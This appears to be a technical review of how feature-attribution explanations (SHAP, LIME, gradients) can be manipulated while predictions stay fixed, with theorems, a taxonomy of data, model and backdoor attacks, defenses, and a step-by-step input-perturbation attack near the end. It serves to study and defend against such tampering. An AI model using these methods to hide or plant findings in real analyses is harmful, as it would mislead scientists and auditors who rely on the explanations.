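# Adversarial manipulation of feature-attribution explanations in scientific discovery

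## How scientists use feature attribution, and what manipulating it means

Feature attribution techniques score each input to a machine-learning model by how much the model relied on it to make a prediction. Scientists use these scores for discovery by training a model to predict, for example, whether a tissue sample is cancerous, and then looking at which genes, image regions or measurements drove its output. Adversarial manipulation of an attribution is a deliberate change to the data, the model or the analysis that alters the scores but leaves the predictions almost the same. This can make an irrelevant feature look important or hide a relevant one. In their survey of such attacks, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) name scientific discovery, audits and debugging as activities that manipulated explanations can mislead.

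A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples well, and researchers then check the function on examples they held back. Each input variable, such as the expression level of one gene or the brightness of one pixel, is a feature. A tumour sample may have thousands of features, which the model turns into a single number, such as a 0.9 probability that the sample is cancerous. A feature attribution method scores each feature's contribution to that number, and the scores themselves are also called attributions. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation summarises many, often by averaging the size of the local scores.

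### How the methods arrive at a score

The simplest score is a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, take the absolute value of each gradient and divide by the total, so that the scores for one image add up to one. Gradients take little computation, but they mislead wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single feature x, where the output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 caused the entire rise in output.

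Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, meaning a neutral input such as a black image, and travels in a straight line to the real input, collecting gradients along the way. For feature i, with input x, baseline x′ and model F, the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the correct score of 1. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but this total doesn't determine how to divide the credit among features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that a curved path from baseline to input also gives scores with the right total.

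LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the record being explained, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It then runs the model on every copy and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights in that sum are the scores.

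Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form, and proposed SHAP as the common standard. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payout. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

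where F is the set of all features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S to go on. The square bracket holds what feature i adds when it joins the group S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a model with two features, A and B, outputs 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it and also meet two other conditions: an absent feature scores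 zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features.

The calculation is vulnerable to manipulation through v(S). Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps with values from other records, called the background data. Ideally those values would be consistent with the remaining features, but many implementations assume that features are independent, which can produce a record with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. The choice of background data therefore affects every score. In the example, the model's prediction of 0.9 uses only the real record, but 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 all depend on the background data. If a different background gave 0.3 for A alone and 0.6 for B alone, the two features' scores would swap and the prediction would stay the same.

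Reputable methods also disagree when nobody is interfering. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of zero for both and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, while Shapley values split it evenly. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, so an analyst has some freedom in what to report without being dishonest.

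### From a score to a laboratory test

Scientists looking for discoveries usually average local attribution scores over many records, because the explanation of a single prediction is of little use to them. They then rank the features by average score and treat the top ten or so as candidates for an experiment. The experiment is the only step that adds information from outside the original data.

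Tideman, Migas and colleagues (2021), in *Automated biomarker candidate discovery in imaging mass spectrometry data*, followed this process up to the shortlist. Imaging mass spectrometry scans a slice of tissue pixel by pixel and records how much it detects of each molecular species, distinguished by mass-to-charge ratio (m/z). A slice through a whole mouse pup gave 164,808 pixels with 879 features each, and a slice of rat kidney gave 591,534 pixels with 1,428 features each. For each anatomical region of interest, the team trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, averaged each feature's absolute SHAP score over all pixels, and kept the ten features with the highest averages. The variant of SHAP they chose spreads credit among correlated molecules, which suits a search for candidates but makes it harder to tell which molecule in a correlated group the classifier depends on.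 They use "candidate" to mean a molecule that deserves further study and validation.

Their kidney example shows why that care is needed. The classifier for the inner medulla, the innermost part of the kidney, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9992. Its top feature, m/z 1401.001, had a global score of 2.036, nearly four times the 0.548 of the third-ranked feature, m/z 1551.213. Yet m/z 1551.213 was the better marker. During sample preparation, fat had probably spread over part of the kidney's outer layer and disturbed the signals of the top two features there. When the team plotted the local scores pixel by pixel, they saw that the top feature pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer in that area, while m/z 1551.213 was abundant only in the inner medulla. The ranking accurately described the classifier but was a poor guide to the kidney, even though nobody had manipulated it.

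One use of feature attribution in pure mathematics ended in a proof. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, investigated whether the geometry of a knot, a closed loop in space, is related to its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right for 78% of the held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. They then scored each measurement by averaging the absolute gradient of the network's error with respect to that measurement over all the knots in a data set. The three that stood out were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number called the meridional translation, μ, and a number called the longitudinal translation, λ. A new network with only these three inputs did about as well as the original.

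The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a "natural slope", the real part of λ/μ, and found that the signature is roughly half of it. They first conjectured that the gap between twice the signature and the slope is bounded by a linear function of the knot's volume. To try to break the conjecture, they built about 36,000 knots and found counterexamples among them. They then revised the bound to include another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, and proved the new version.

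Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, objects that the network's part in this was small. With about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, he thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the same relationship. It is plausible that nobody needed a neural network, but that doesn't settle what would have happened if the attribution had been wrong. After computing the scores, the researchers retrained the network ten times with different random seeds and data splits, trained a new network on three inputs, searched for counterexamples, and proved the theorem. A doctored ranking would fairly clearly have wasted the mathematicians' time without giving them a false theorem. A biologist with a shortlist of ten molecules has no proof to rely on, and every check requires an experiment.

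### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

Feature attribution describes which features a model uses, but a scientist wants to publish a claim about which features matter in the world, for example in kidneys or tumours. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a piece of message-header text that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This finding was correct and useful as a description of the classifier but worthless as evidence about atheism.

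Readers easily mistake a claim about the model for a claim about the world. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that users in medicine and economics often take an attribution as causal insight, concluding, for example, that an image shows a malignant tumour *because of* the highlighted section. Tideman and colleagues explicitly assume that because their classifier predicts so well, it is probably a good approximation of the biochemistry that generated the data, so a signal that raises the predicted probability of brain tissue also raises the real one. This is reasonable for a statistical association in carefully labelled tissue. However, it offers no protection against manipulation, because explanation attacks are designed to leave predictive performance intact, so a scientist would see high accuracy with or without an attack.

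Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that attributions can support claims about the world if researchers use what they already know about the subject to turn the attribution into a hypothesis, then test it with new experiments. The usual machine-learning workflow tests only on existing data, since the held-out records come from the same experiment as the training records. On their account, a useful test has to distinguish between explanations that fit the old data equally well. Suppose a gene tops the ranking for tumour samples. Tumours may express it differently, or the hospital that supplied them may have stored its samples for longer. Testing fresh tumour and healthy tissue, all stored in the same way, would distinguish between these explanations, but looking at the attribution scores again would not. Manipulation adds another possible explanation, which is that somebody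 arranged the ranking.

An attacker can corrupt the inference from attribution scores to the model, or from the model to the world. One kind of attack falsifies the scores without changing how the model depends on its features, so even the claim about the model is wrong. Another kind changes the model or its training data so that the model really does use a different feature. The attribution is then true of the model, but the claim about the world is false.

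### What an attacker can change

Baniecki and Biecek write f for the model, x for the record and g(f, x) for the explanation. The most common attack replaces x with a slightly different x′ such that f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′). Such attacks are possible because fixing the model's output only loosely constrains the explanation. The survey describes ten attacks and sorts them by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explanation itself. In a laboratory, it matters just as much who is in a position to carry them out. The survey does not sort attacks this way, so the table adds the likely attackers.

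| What changes | What stays the same | Who could do it | Name in Baniecki and Biecek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record that the scientist wants explained | The model, and its prediction for that record | An outsider with access to the file; a data supplier | Adversarial example |
| The background data | The model and all its predictions | A data supplier; the analyst | Data poisoning, for example by biased sampling |
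| The training data | The outward appearance of a normal training run | A data supplier | Data poisoning in training |
| The model | Predictions on realistic data | A model supplier; the analyst | Model manipulation; adversarial model |
| The model, plus a trigger pattern in certain inputs | The prediction, with or without the trigger | A model supplier who can also reach the inputs | Backdoor attack |
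| The explanation, or the choice of analysis | The data and the model | The analyst | Trust manipulation |

The survey also covers attacks on fairness measures and backdoors that alter the prediction, but these are less relevant to a scientist who uses the model only to rank features.

Of the people in the table, the analyst can manipulate an explanation most easily, because choosing a background sample, an attribution method and a model is ordinary work that leaves no trace of tampering. Searching among acceptable models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand is called X-hacking. An outsider needs access and usually some knowledge of the model. Some of the same damage can also happen without an adversary. Ghorbani and colleagues note that measurement bias could also produce the small systematic input changes they study.

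It is harder to tell from the survey how far this threatens laboratory work. Most of the attacks it lists assume that the model is a neural network. Of the 11 studies on image classifiers, 8 use ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The tabular data come largely from lending, crime and income records, with a few medical data sets, and the survey's list of attacks names no gene-expression or mass-spectrometry data. As of 2023, then, the danger to biological discovery was mostly extrapolated from other kinds of data.

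A manipulated explanation seems harder to spot in scientific discovery than in the settings researchers usually study. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, consider the person reading the explanation. Readers can compare it with the one they would have given themselves, so which manipulations go unnoticed depends on the reader's expertise and on what the explanation is for. A radiologist will object if a pneumonia-detection model highlights the corner of the scan. Someone searching for an unknown biomarker has no expected answer to compare with and is hoping to see an unfamiliar molecule at the top of the list.

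### How to measure the change

Experiments on manipulation mostly report one of two numbers, both of which Ghorbani and colleagues use. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete ranking of features before and after the attack. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and there are n features without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between the feature rankings before and after manipulation is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that are still in the top k after manipulation.

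Rank correlation and top-k overlap can give opposite results. If the ten highest-ranked of 1,000 genes change places with the ten just below them, the rank correlation is still 0.99999, but the top-10 overlap is zero, and a laboratory working from the shortlist would test ten different genes. If instead the top ten stay in place and the other 990 are shuffled at random, the overlap is perfect and the correlation is about 0.03. For discovery, top-k overlap is usually the better measure, with k set to the length of the shortlist.

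The measured similarity between two attributions also depends on how it is calculated. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts overlap among the top half of the words in a sentence. Two unrelated rankings would share about half of those words by chance, compared with about 1% for the top ten of 879 molecules. The same paper sets negative correlations to zero, so a reversed ranking and an unrelated one get the same value. *A Note about* (2018), a short paper on local explanation methods, shows that when half of the features score zero in both lists, the rank correlation exceeds 0.8 even if the remaining scores are random. Sparse data, in which most features score zero for any given record, can therefore make an attribution look far more stable than it is.

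Top-k overlap and rank correlation don't measure how far a particular feature moves in the ranking. If an attacker pushes one gene from 3rd place to 400th among 1,000 and leaves the order of the others alone, the top-10 overlap is 0.9 and the rank correlation is 0.999. Both values would suggest that the explanation is stable, so an experiment on hiding or planting a finding also has to report the targeted feature's final rank.

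## Mathematical results: why attributions can change while predictions do not

A prediction is a single number, while its attribution may contain thousands, so the attribution can vary a lot while the prediction stays the same. This variation can come from the shape of the model near the record, regions of input space where there are no data, and features that duplicate each other. Popular methods also compress a model so heavily that very different models can receive the same scores.

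### Curvature near the record

A gradient describes a model at one point only. If a record x moves by a small amount δ, the gradient of the model's score S changes by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that holds how fast each feature's gradient changes as each feature moves. In a linear model, S = w·x, the gradient equals the weights w everywhere. The Hessian is zero, so no change to the record can alter the gradient.

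Ghorbani and colleagues work through the simplest model that bends, a weighted sum passed through a curved function g, so that S = g(w·x). Its gradient is w·g′(w·x), and a shift δ changes that gradient by w(w·δ)g″(w·x). Dividing the change by the gradient gives the relative change in each feature's importance:

$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by at most ε. The shift that increases w·δ the most is δ = ε·sign(w), which raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If d features have equal weights and the squared weights add up to one, each weight is 1/√d, so w·δ = ε√d. This is 10ε for 100 features and 100ε for 10,000, so shifts too small to notice in any single gene can add up to a large effect.

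This growth depends on the model spreading its weight widely. A model that relies equally on 25 genes has a sum of 5, however many other genes are in the file. High dimension allows many small shifts at once, but their combined length also grows, as ε√d, so the model isn't more sensitive per unit of distance.

The one-layer model does not explain an attack that changes the ranking but keeps the prediction, because all its gradients change by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The shift that changes the gradients most also moves the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues separate changes in the gradient from changes in the prediction by adding a layer, so that S is a sum of terms v_j·g(w_j·x). The gradient is then a mixture of the weight vectors w_j, in proportions that depend on the record. If those vectors are at right angles, the gradient changes fastest along one of them,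 while the prediction changes fastest along the mixture. An attacker can therefore look for a shift that alters the mixture but barely affects the prediction.

A model with two features and the output x₁² + x₂² shows how attributions can change while the prediction does not. The output is 25 at both (3, 4) and (4, 3), but the gradient is (6, 8) at the first point and (8, 6) at the second, so the top-ranked feature changes from x₂ to x₁. All the points with output 25 lie on a circle of radius 5, and moving along the circle turns the gradient without changing the output. On a circle of radius 0.05, a move one hundredth as long turns the gradient by the same angle.

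Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turn this picture into a bound for neural networks. The records that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Let h be the gradient scaled to length one, and let p and p₀ be two nearby records on the same surface. Then

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

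where λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d_g is the shortest distance along the surface, C is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the network's units bend. For the circle of radius 5, the curvature is 0.2 and the path from (3, 4) to (4, 3) is 1.42 long. The bound is therefore 0.284, and the actual change is 0.283. The proof limits the network's second derivatives, converts that limit into one on curvature, and adds up the largest possible turn along the path.

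The bound guarantees little for ordinary networks. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks' surfaces of equal output consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem covers a smooth substitute for the ReLU, but as β increases and the substitute approaches the ReLU, the bound grows. The bound also allows very different explanations for two records that are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

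Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, with β around one. This tightens the bound, but the scores then describe the copy rather than the network that made the prediction. Experiments on photographs show that damaging shifts exist, which an upper bound can't establish.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct both before and after the record is shifted, and that the fragility is in the network. The attribution therefore describes the model correctly at one record, but perhaps not at any nearby. A scientist who reads it as a fact about a type of tissue is assuming that the network behaves similarly across similar records, which it may not.

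### Freedom where there are no data

An attacker who controls the model can change attributions without altering the records. Realistic records usually occupy only a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold, because features constrain one another. Training determines the model's behaviour inside that region but leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9, income a weight of 0.1 and taxes paid a weight of zero. Everyone pays 40% tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Judging by the gradient, the model now seems to decide almost entirely on finances,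 although it discriminates as much as before. The same method works for any exact linear relation between features. If ŵ·x = b for all the data, adding λ(ŵ·x − b) to the model changes its gradient from w to w + λŵ, for any λ the attacker chooses.

Their general theorem covers curved manifolds. Suppose the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. Any smooth function on that surface extends to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. For any model and any target explanation, there is then a second model with identical predictions on all the data, whose explanation matches the target to within

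$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(h_i-h_i^{t})^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

Here h is the second model's explanation, hᵗ is the target, and all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The predictions fix only d of the D components, and each fixed component adds at most one to the sum. The result applies to gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a network's layers.

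If 1,000 genes varied along only 50 independent directions, the bound would be 0.05. Because it applies to the average error, 50 scores could still miss their targets by the full range. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can place ten particular genes at the top of the ranking. If a gene can vary in the data while all the others stay fixed, the predictions on real data already determine its gradient. The theorem also proves only that a suitable function exists, and an attacker still has to train a network that approximates it.

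This theorem does not cover SHAP and LIME, but they can be manipulated for a related reason. Both run the model on altered records, many of which are off-manifold. Whoever builds the model can choose its outputs on those records without changing its predictions on real data, and a well-known attack on both methods works this way.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg construct a model whose first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every data point, although the model's output at those points clearly depends on that feature. The data lie on a ring in a plane, and an optimisation program chooses the model's outputs off the ring to make the first feature's SHAP values zero. Scientists routinely discard features with a low average SHAP value, so they could discard one that the model depends on.

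Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a remedy. They define the extended support as every combination of values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur together. A feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model ignores that feature there. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before computing the scores. For KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation of SHAP, a small average score likewise guarantees that removing the feature has little effect on the predictions.

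The guarantee is useful to a scientist only when a feature scores low on shuffled data, which is a good reason to drop it from the model. A high score may reflect only the model's behaviour on combinations of feature values that don't occur in real tissue.

### Redundant features

Duplicated information gives an attacker, or an unlucky analyst, the same freedom in a form that is easy to calculate. Suppose genes A and B have identical expression levels in every sample, and a model outputs cA + (1 − c)B. Rewriting this as B + c(A − B) shows that it is the loan trick again, because A − B is zero throughout the data. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and SHAP both score each gene in a linear model as its weight times its value. For a sample with A = B = 2, the results are:

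| c | Model | Prediction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3A − 2B | 2 | 6 | −4 |

At c = 3, gene B appears to work against the outcome, and a biologist might reasonably look for an inhibitor. An experiment that changes one gene without the other would help distinguish between values of c, but more samples of the same kind would not, because every value fits them equally well.

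All three attributions accurately describe their models, and the error arises only when someone treats them as claims about the genes. Ordinary training choices can also set c, without an adversary. A common penalty on squared weights gives c = 0.5, while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for any c from 0 to 1, so details of the software can determine which gene is credited.

Real genes are rarely exact copies, but the freedom to shift weight between them without noticeably changing the predictions shrinks gradually as they diverge. If A and B both have a standard deviation of one and a correlation of ρ, moving all the weight from A to B changes the predictions by B − A, which has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.45 at 0.9. A change of 0.14 is easy to miss in noisy data, and a change of 0.45 might also be easy to miss in a small study.

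Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version in *The Attribution Impossibility* and check it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They show that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order a pair of features differently. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration, and complete if it decides every pair. Suppose one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. A complete ranking must pick an order, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it uses that order for both models and is therefore unfaithful to the second.

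The theorem almost restates its premise, since one ranking can't match two models that rank the features differently. It is interesting because the premise is easily met. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the process that produced the data, and the type of model allows their roles to be swapped. Swapping them in any model that scores them differently gives a second model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. Both models then belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. Retraining from a new random seed should reverse the order of the two features half the time, and Caraker and colleagues measured a reversal rate of 48% on a breast cancer data set.

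How unevenly the scores are spread across correlated features depends on the type of model. Lasso, a linear method that penalises absolute weights, typically keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest. Random forests average many independently trained trees, so the scores even out as trees are added. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors, which favours the feature chosen first. An idealised calculation gives that feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the others, or 5.26 times at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the ratio of feature use was only 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. These results support the formula as little more than an order-of-magnitude prediction, which is how Caraker and colleagues treat it.

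They resolve this by giving up completeness. They average SHAP scores over many independently trained models, which produces a tie between interchangeable features. For a discovery project, a tie is less misleading than an arbitrary winner, because the laboratory then has reason to test both genes or neither. Averaging protects against an unlucky seed, but it would not protect against an analyst who selects which models to average.

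### Different models with the same scores

The examples so far keep the predictions and change the scores. A model's behavior can also change while the scores stay the same, which limits what anyone can infer from an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is unrelated to whether a method ranks every pair. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

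The user in this setting wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to δ in either direction from its present value. A complete method can't determine this, as the case of a single feature shows. The score must then equal f(x) minus the average of f over the background data. Suppose a gene has an expression level of 5 in the record, and the background records are split evenly between levels of 0 and 5. The score is (f(5) − f(0))/2, so a model that is flat around 5 gets the same score as one that rises steeply there, as long as the two agree at 0 and 5. The flat model can also be given any score by changing only its output at 0.

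Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any behaviour near the record and any number, they construct a model that has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. Two assumptions make the construction possible:

- Some of the background data must lie outside the small interval around the feature's present value, so that there is somewhere to alter the model.
- The type of model must be flexible enough to follow the chosen behaviour inside the interval and a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

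The main theorem follows. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the output doesn't depend on this feature here" and "it does". Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first and sensitivity the probability of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

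A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP could still be informative for most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived cases. For a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, and SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of local behaviour. Simple gradients and LIME did much better than that on some of the tabular data sets, but no better than guessing on the images.

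Several routes remain open:

- For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly.
- For a sufficiently small change in one feature, the plain gradient gives the right answer, even where SHAP and integrated gradients can fail.
- Further assumptions about the data or the training procedure might rule out the troublesome models, although a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough.
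- A user can skip attribution and run the model repeatedly on altered records. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features examined together.

The theorem also uses the scores from a single record, so it does not directly cover a ranking made by averaging over thousands of records. Averaging gives a scientist more information, but it doesn't always solve the problem. In the ring example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the individual scores are zero, so their average is also zero.

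In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) approach the same problem by asking whether an explanation narrows down how the model could behave. A gradient is uninformative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function. This is compatible with the result for very small changes, because the slope at one point does not limit the function's value at any fixed distance away. SHAP is likewise uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative for suitably simple classes, such as functions with low gradients and curvature, or trees of limited depth.

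This gives analysts a reason to prefer simple models. If an analyst commits to shallow trees or a smooth function before seeing any scores, the attribution can provide information that it wouldn't provide for an unrestricted model. The analyst has to keep to that commitment, because the guarantee covers only models in the restricted class.

### How the method fills in removed features

Much of the freedom described above depends on how the attribution method fills in a removed feature. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three ways of doing this:

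- Baseline filling uses a fixed value, such as zero.
- Marginal filling draws values from other records and ignores the features that remain.
- Conditional filling draws values that are plausible given the features that remain.

Marginal filling is what can pair a toddler's height with an adult's weight. Only conditional filling keeps the altered record on the data manifold.

For Shapley values with d features, Lin and colleagues show that replacing a model f with another model f′ changes the attribution φ of a record x by at most

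$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\;\|f-f'\|_\infty$$

where the last term is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With conditional filling, that largest difference is taken over realistic records only. With baseline or marginal filling, it is taken over all possible inputs, including the ones where an attacker can do as he likes.

The method computes v(S), the model's output with only the features in S, by averaging over records in which the other features are filled in. If all those records are realistic and the two models differ by at most 0.01 on realistic records, v(S) also differs by at most 0.01. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two values of v, so it can change by at most 0.02. Combining d changes of that size gives the factor 2√d.

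In the two-gene model, suppose both genes average zero across the samples, and take the sample with A = B = 2 again. To remove B, marginal filling replaces it with values from other samples, which average zero, so the model outputs 2c on average. The Shapley values are then 2c for A and 2 − 2c for B, so anyone who can choose c can change the scores. Conditional filling sets B to 2, because B must be 2 when A is 2, so the output is 2 for every c. The output is also 2 if A is removed instead. Each gene therefore contributes 2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so both score 1 whatever c is.

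Lin and colleagues tested almost the same case with four features, the first two of them identical. One logistic model had weights 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1. Their Shapley values were nearly equal with conditional filling but could differ greatly with baseline or marginal filling. The advantage of conditional filling shrank when the first two features were less strongly correlated, because the two models then disagreed on real data as well.

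The bound gives limited protection. It uses the largest difference on any realistic record, which a test of average accuracy doesn't measure. It also limits the size of the scores but not their order. If a rise of 0.5 in probability were divided equally among 879 molecules, each would score less than 0.0006, so a permitted change of 0.02 could rearrange the whole list. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, so actual changes may be much smaller.

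Conditional filling also has a drawback. At c = 1 the model is just A and never uses B, but B still scores 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, which found that conditional SHAP can give a large score to a feature that is irrelevant to the model. Such a score describes the model wrongly, but it may be a more useful hint about biology than the marginal score, because B predicts the outcome as well as A does. It still can't show which gene, if either, has an effect.

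Anders and colleagues' remedy for gradients has the same trade-off. They keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold. In the two-gene model, the gradient (c, 1 − c) becomes (0.5, 0.5) for every c, so the attacker can no longer manipulate it, but the unused gene again gets half the credit. This seems hard to avoid, because a model that uses A and a model that uses B are the same function on the data, so any method that depends only on behaviour there must give them the same scores.

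The choice of filling also affects how much the scores can change when the record changes. With baseline or marginal filling, the bound on this sensitivity is proportional to L, the model's maximum steepness. With conditional filling, it is proportional to L + 2BM, where B is the model's largest possible output and M measures how quickly the plausible values of the missing features change with the remaining ones. For two normally distributed features and outputs of at most one, 2BM is about 3 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99. By comparison, L is about 1.5 for the logistic model with weights 5, 0, 3 and 1. Conditional filling protects better against a tampered model, but its guarantee against a tampered record is weaker, especially when features are highly correlated.

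These results assume that the software uses the exact conditional distribution. In practice, an analyst has to estimate it, often by training a second model to generate the missing values. Lin and colleagues describe this estimation as more complex and error-prone than the alternatives. If the second model generates unrealistic values, the altered records leave the data manifold and the protection weakens. A supplier or an analyst could also tamper with the second model.

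## Experiments that alter the input being explained

The simplest explanation attack leaves the trained model alone and changes only the record that somebody wants explained. Ghorbani and colleagues published the first one, and most later experiments follow their design. Let x be a photograph, I(x) its attribution and δ the change that the attacker makes. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

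where D measures the difference between the two attributions. No pixel may move by more than ε, so that the photograph looks the same, and the predicted label has to stay put. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D:

- The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the k pixels that ranked highest at the start.
- The mass-centre attack moves the centre of mass of the scores as far across the image as possible, because that is where a viewer tends to look.
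- The targeted attack raises the combined score inside a region that the attacker chose beforehand.

An attacker would use a top-k attack to hide a real gene and a targeted attack to plant a false one. The mass-centre attack has no counterpart in a gene table because the columns could be in any order.

To find δ, the attacker computes how D responds to each pixel, moves every pixel by half a brightness unit in the direction that increases D, and repeats this 300 times. The attacker keeps the version whose attribution changed most among those that still get the original label. The required second derivatives are zero almost everywhere for a network of ReLUs, so the attacker computes each step on a smoothed copy of the network and tests the finished photograph on the original.

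### Photographs

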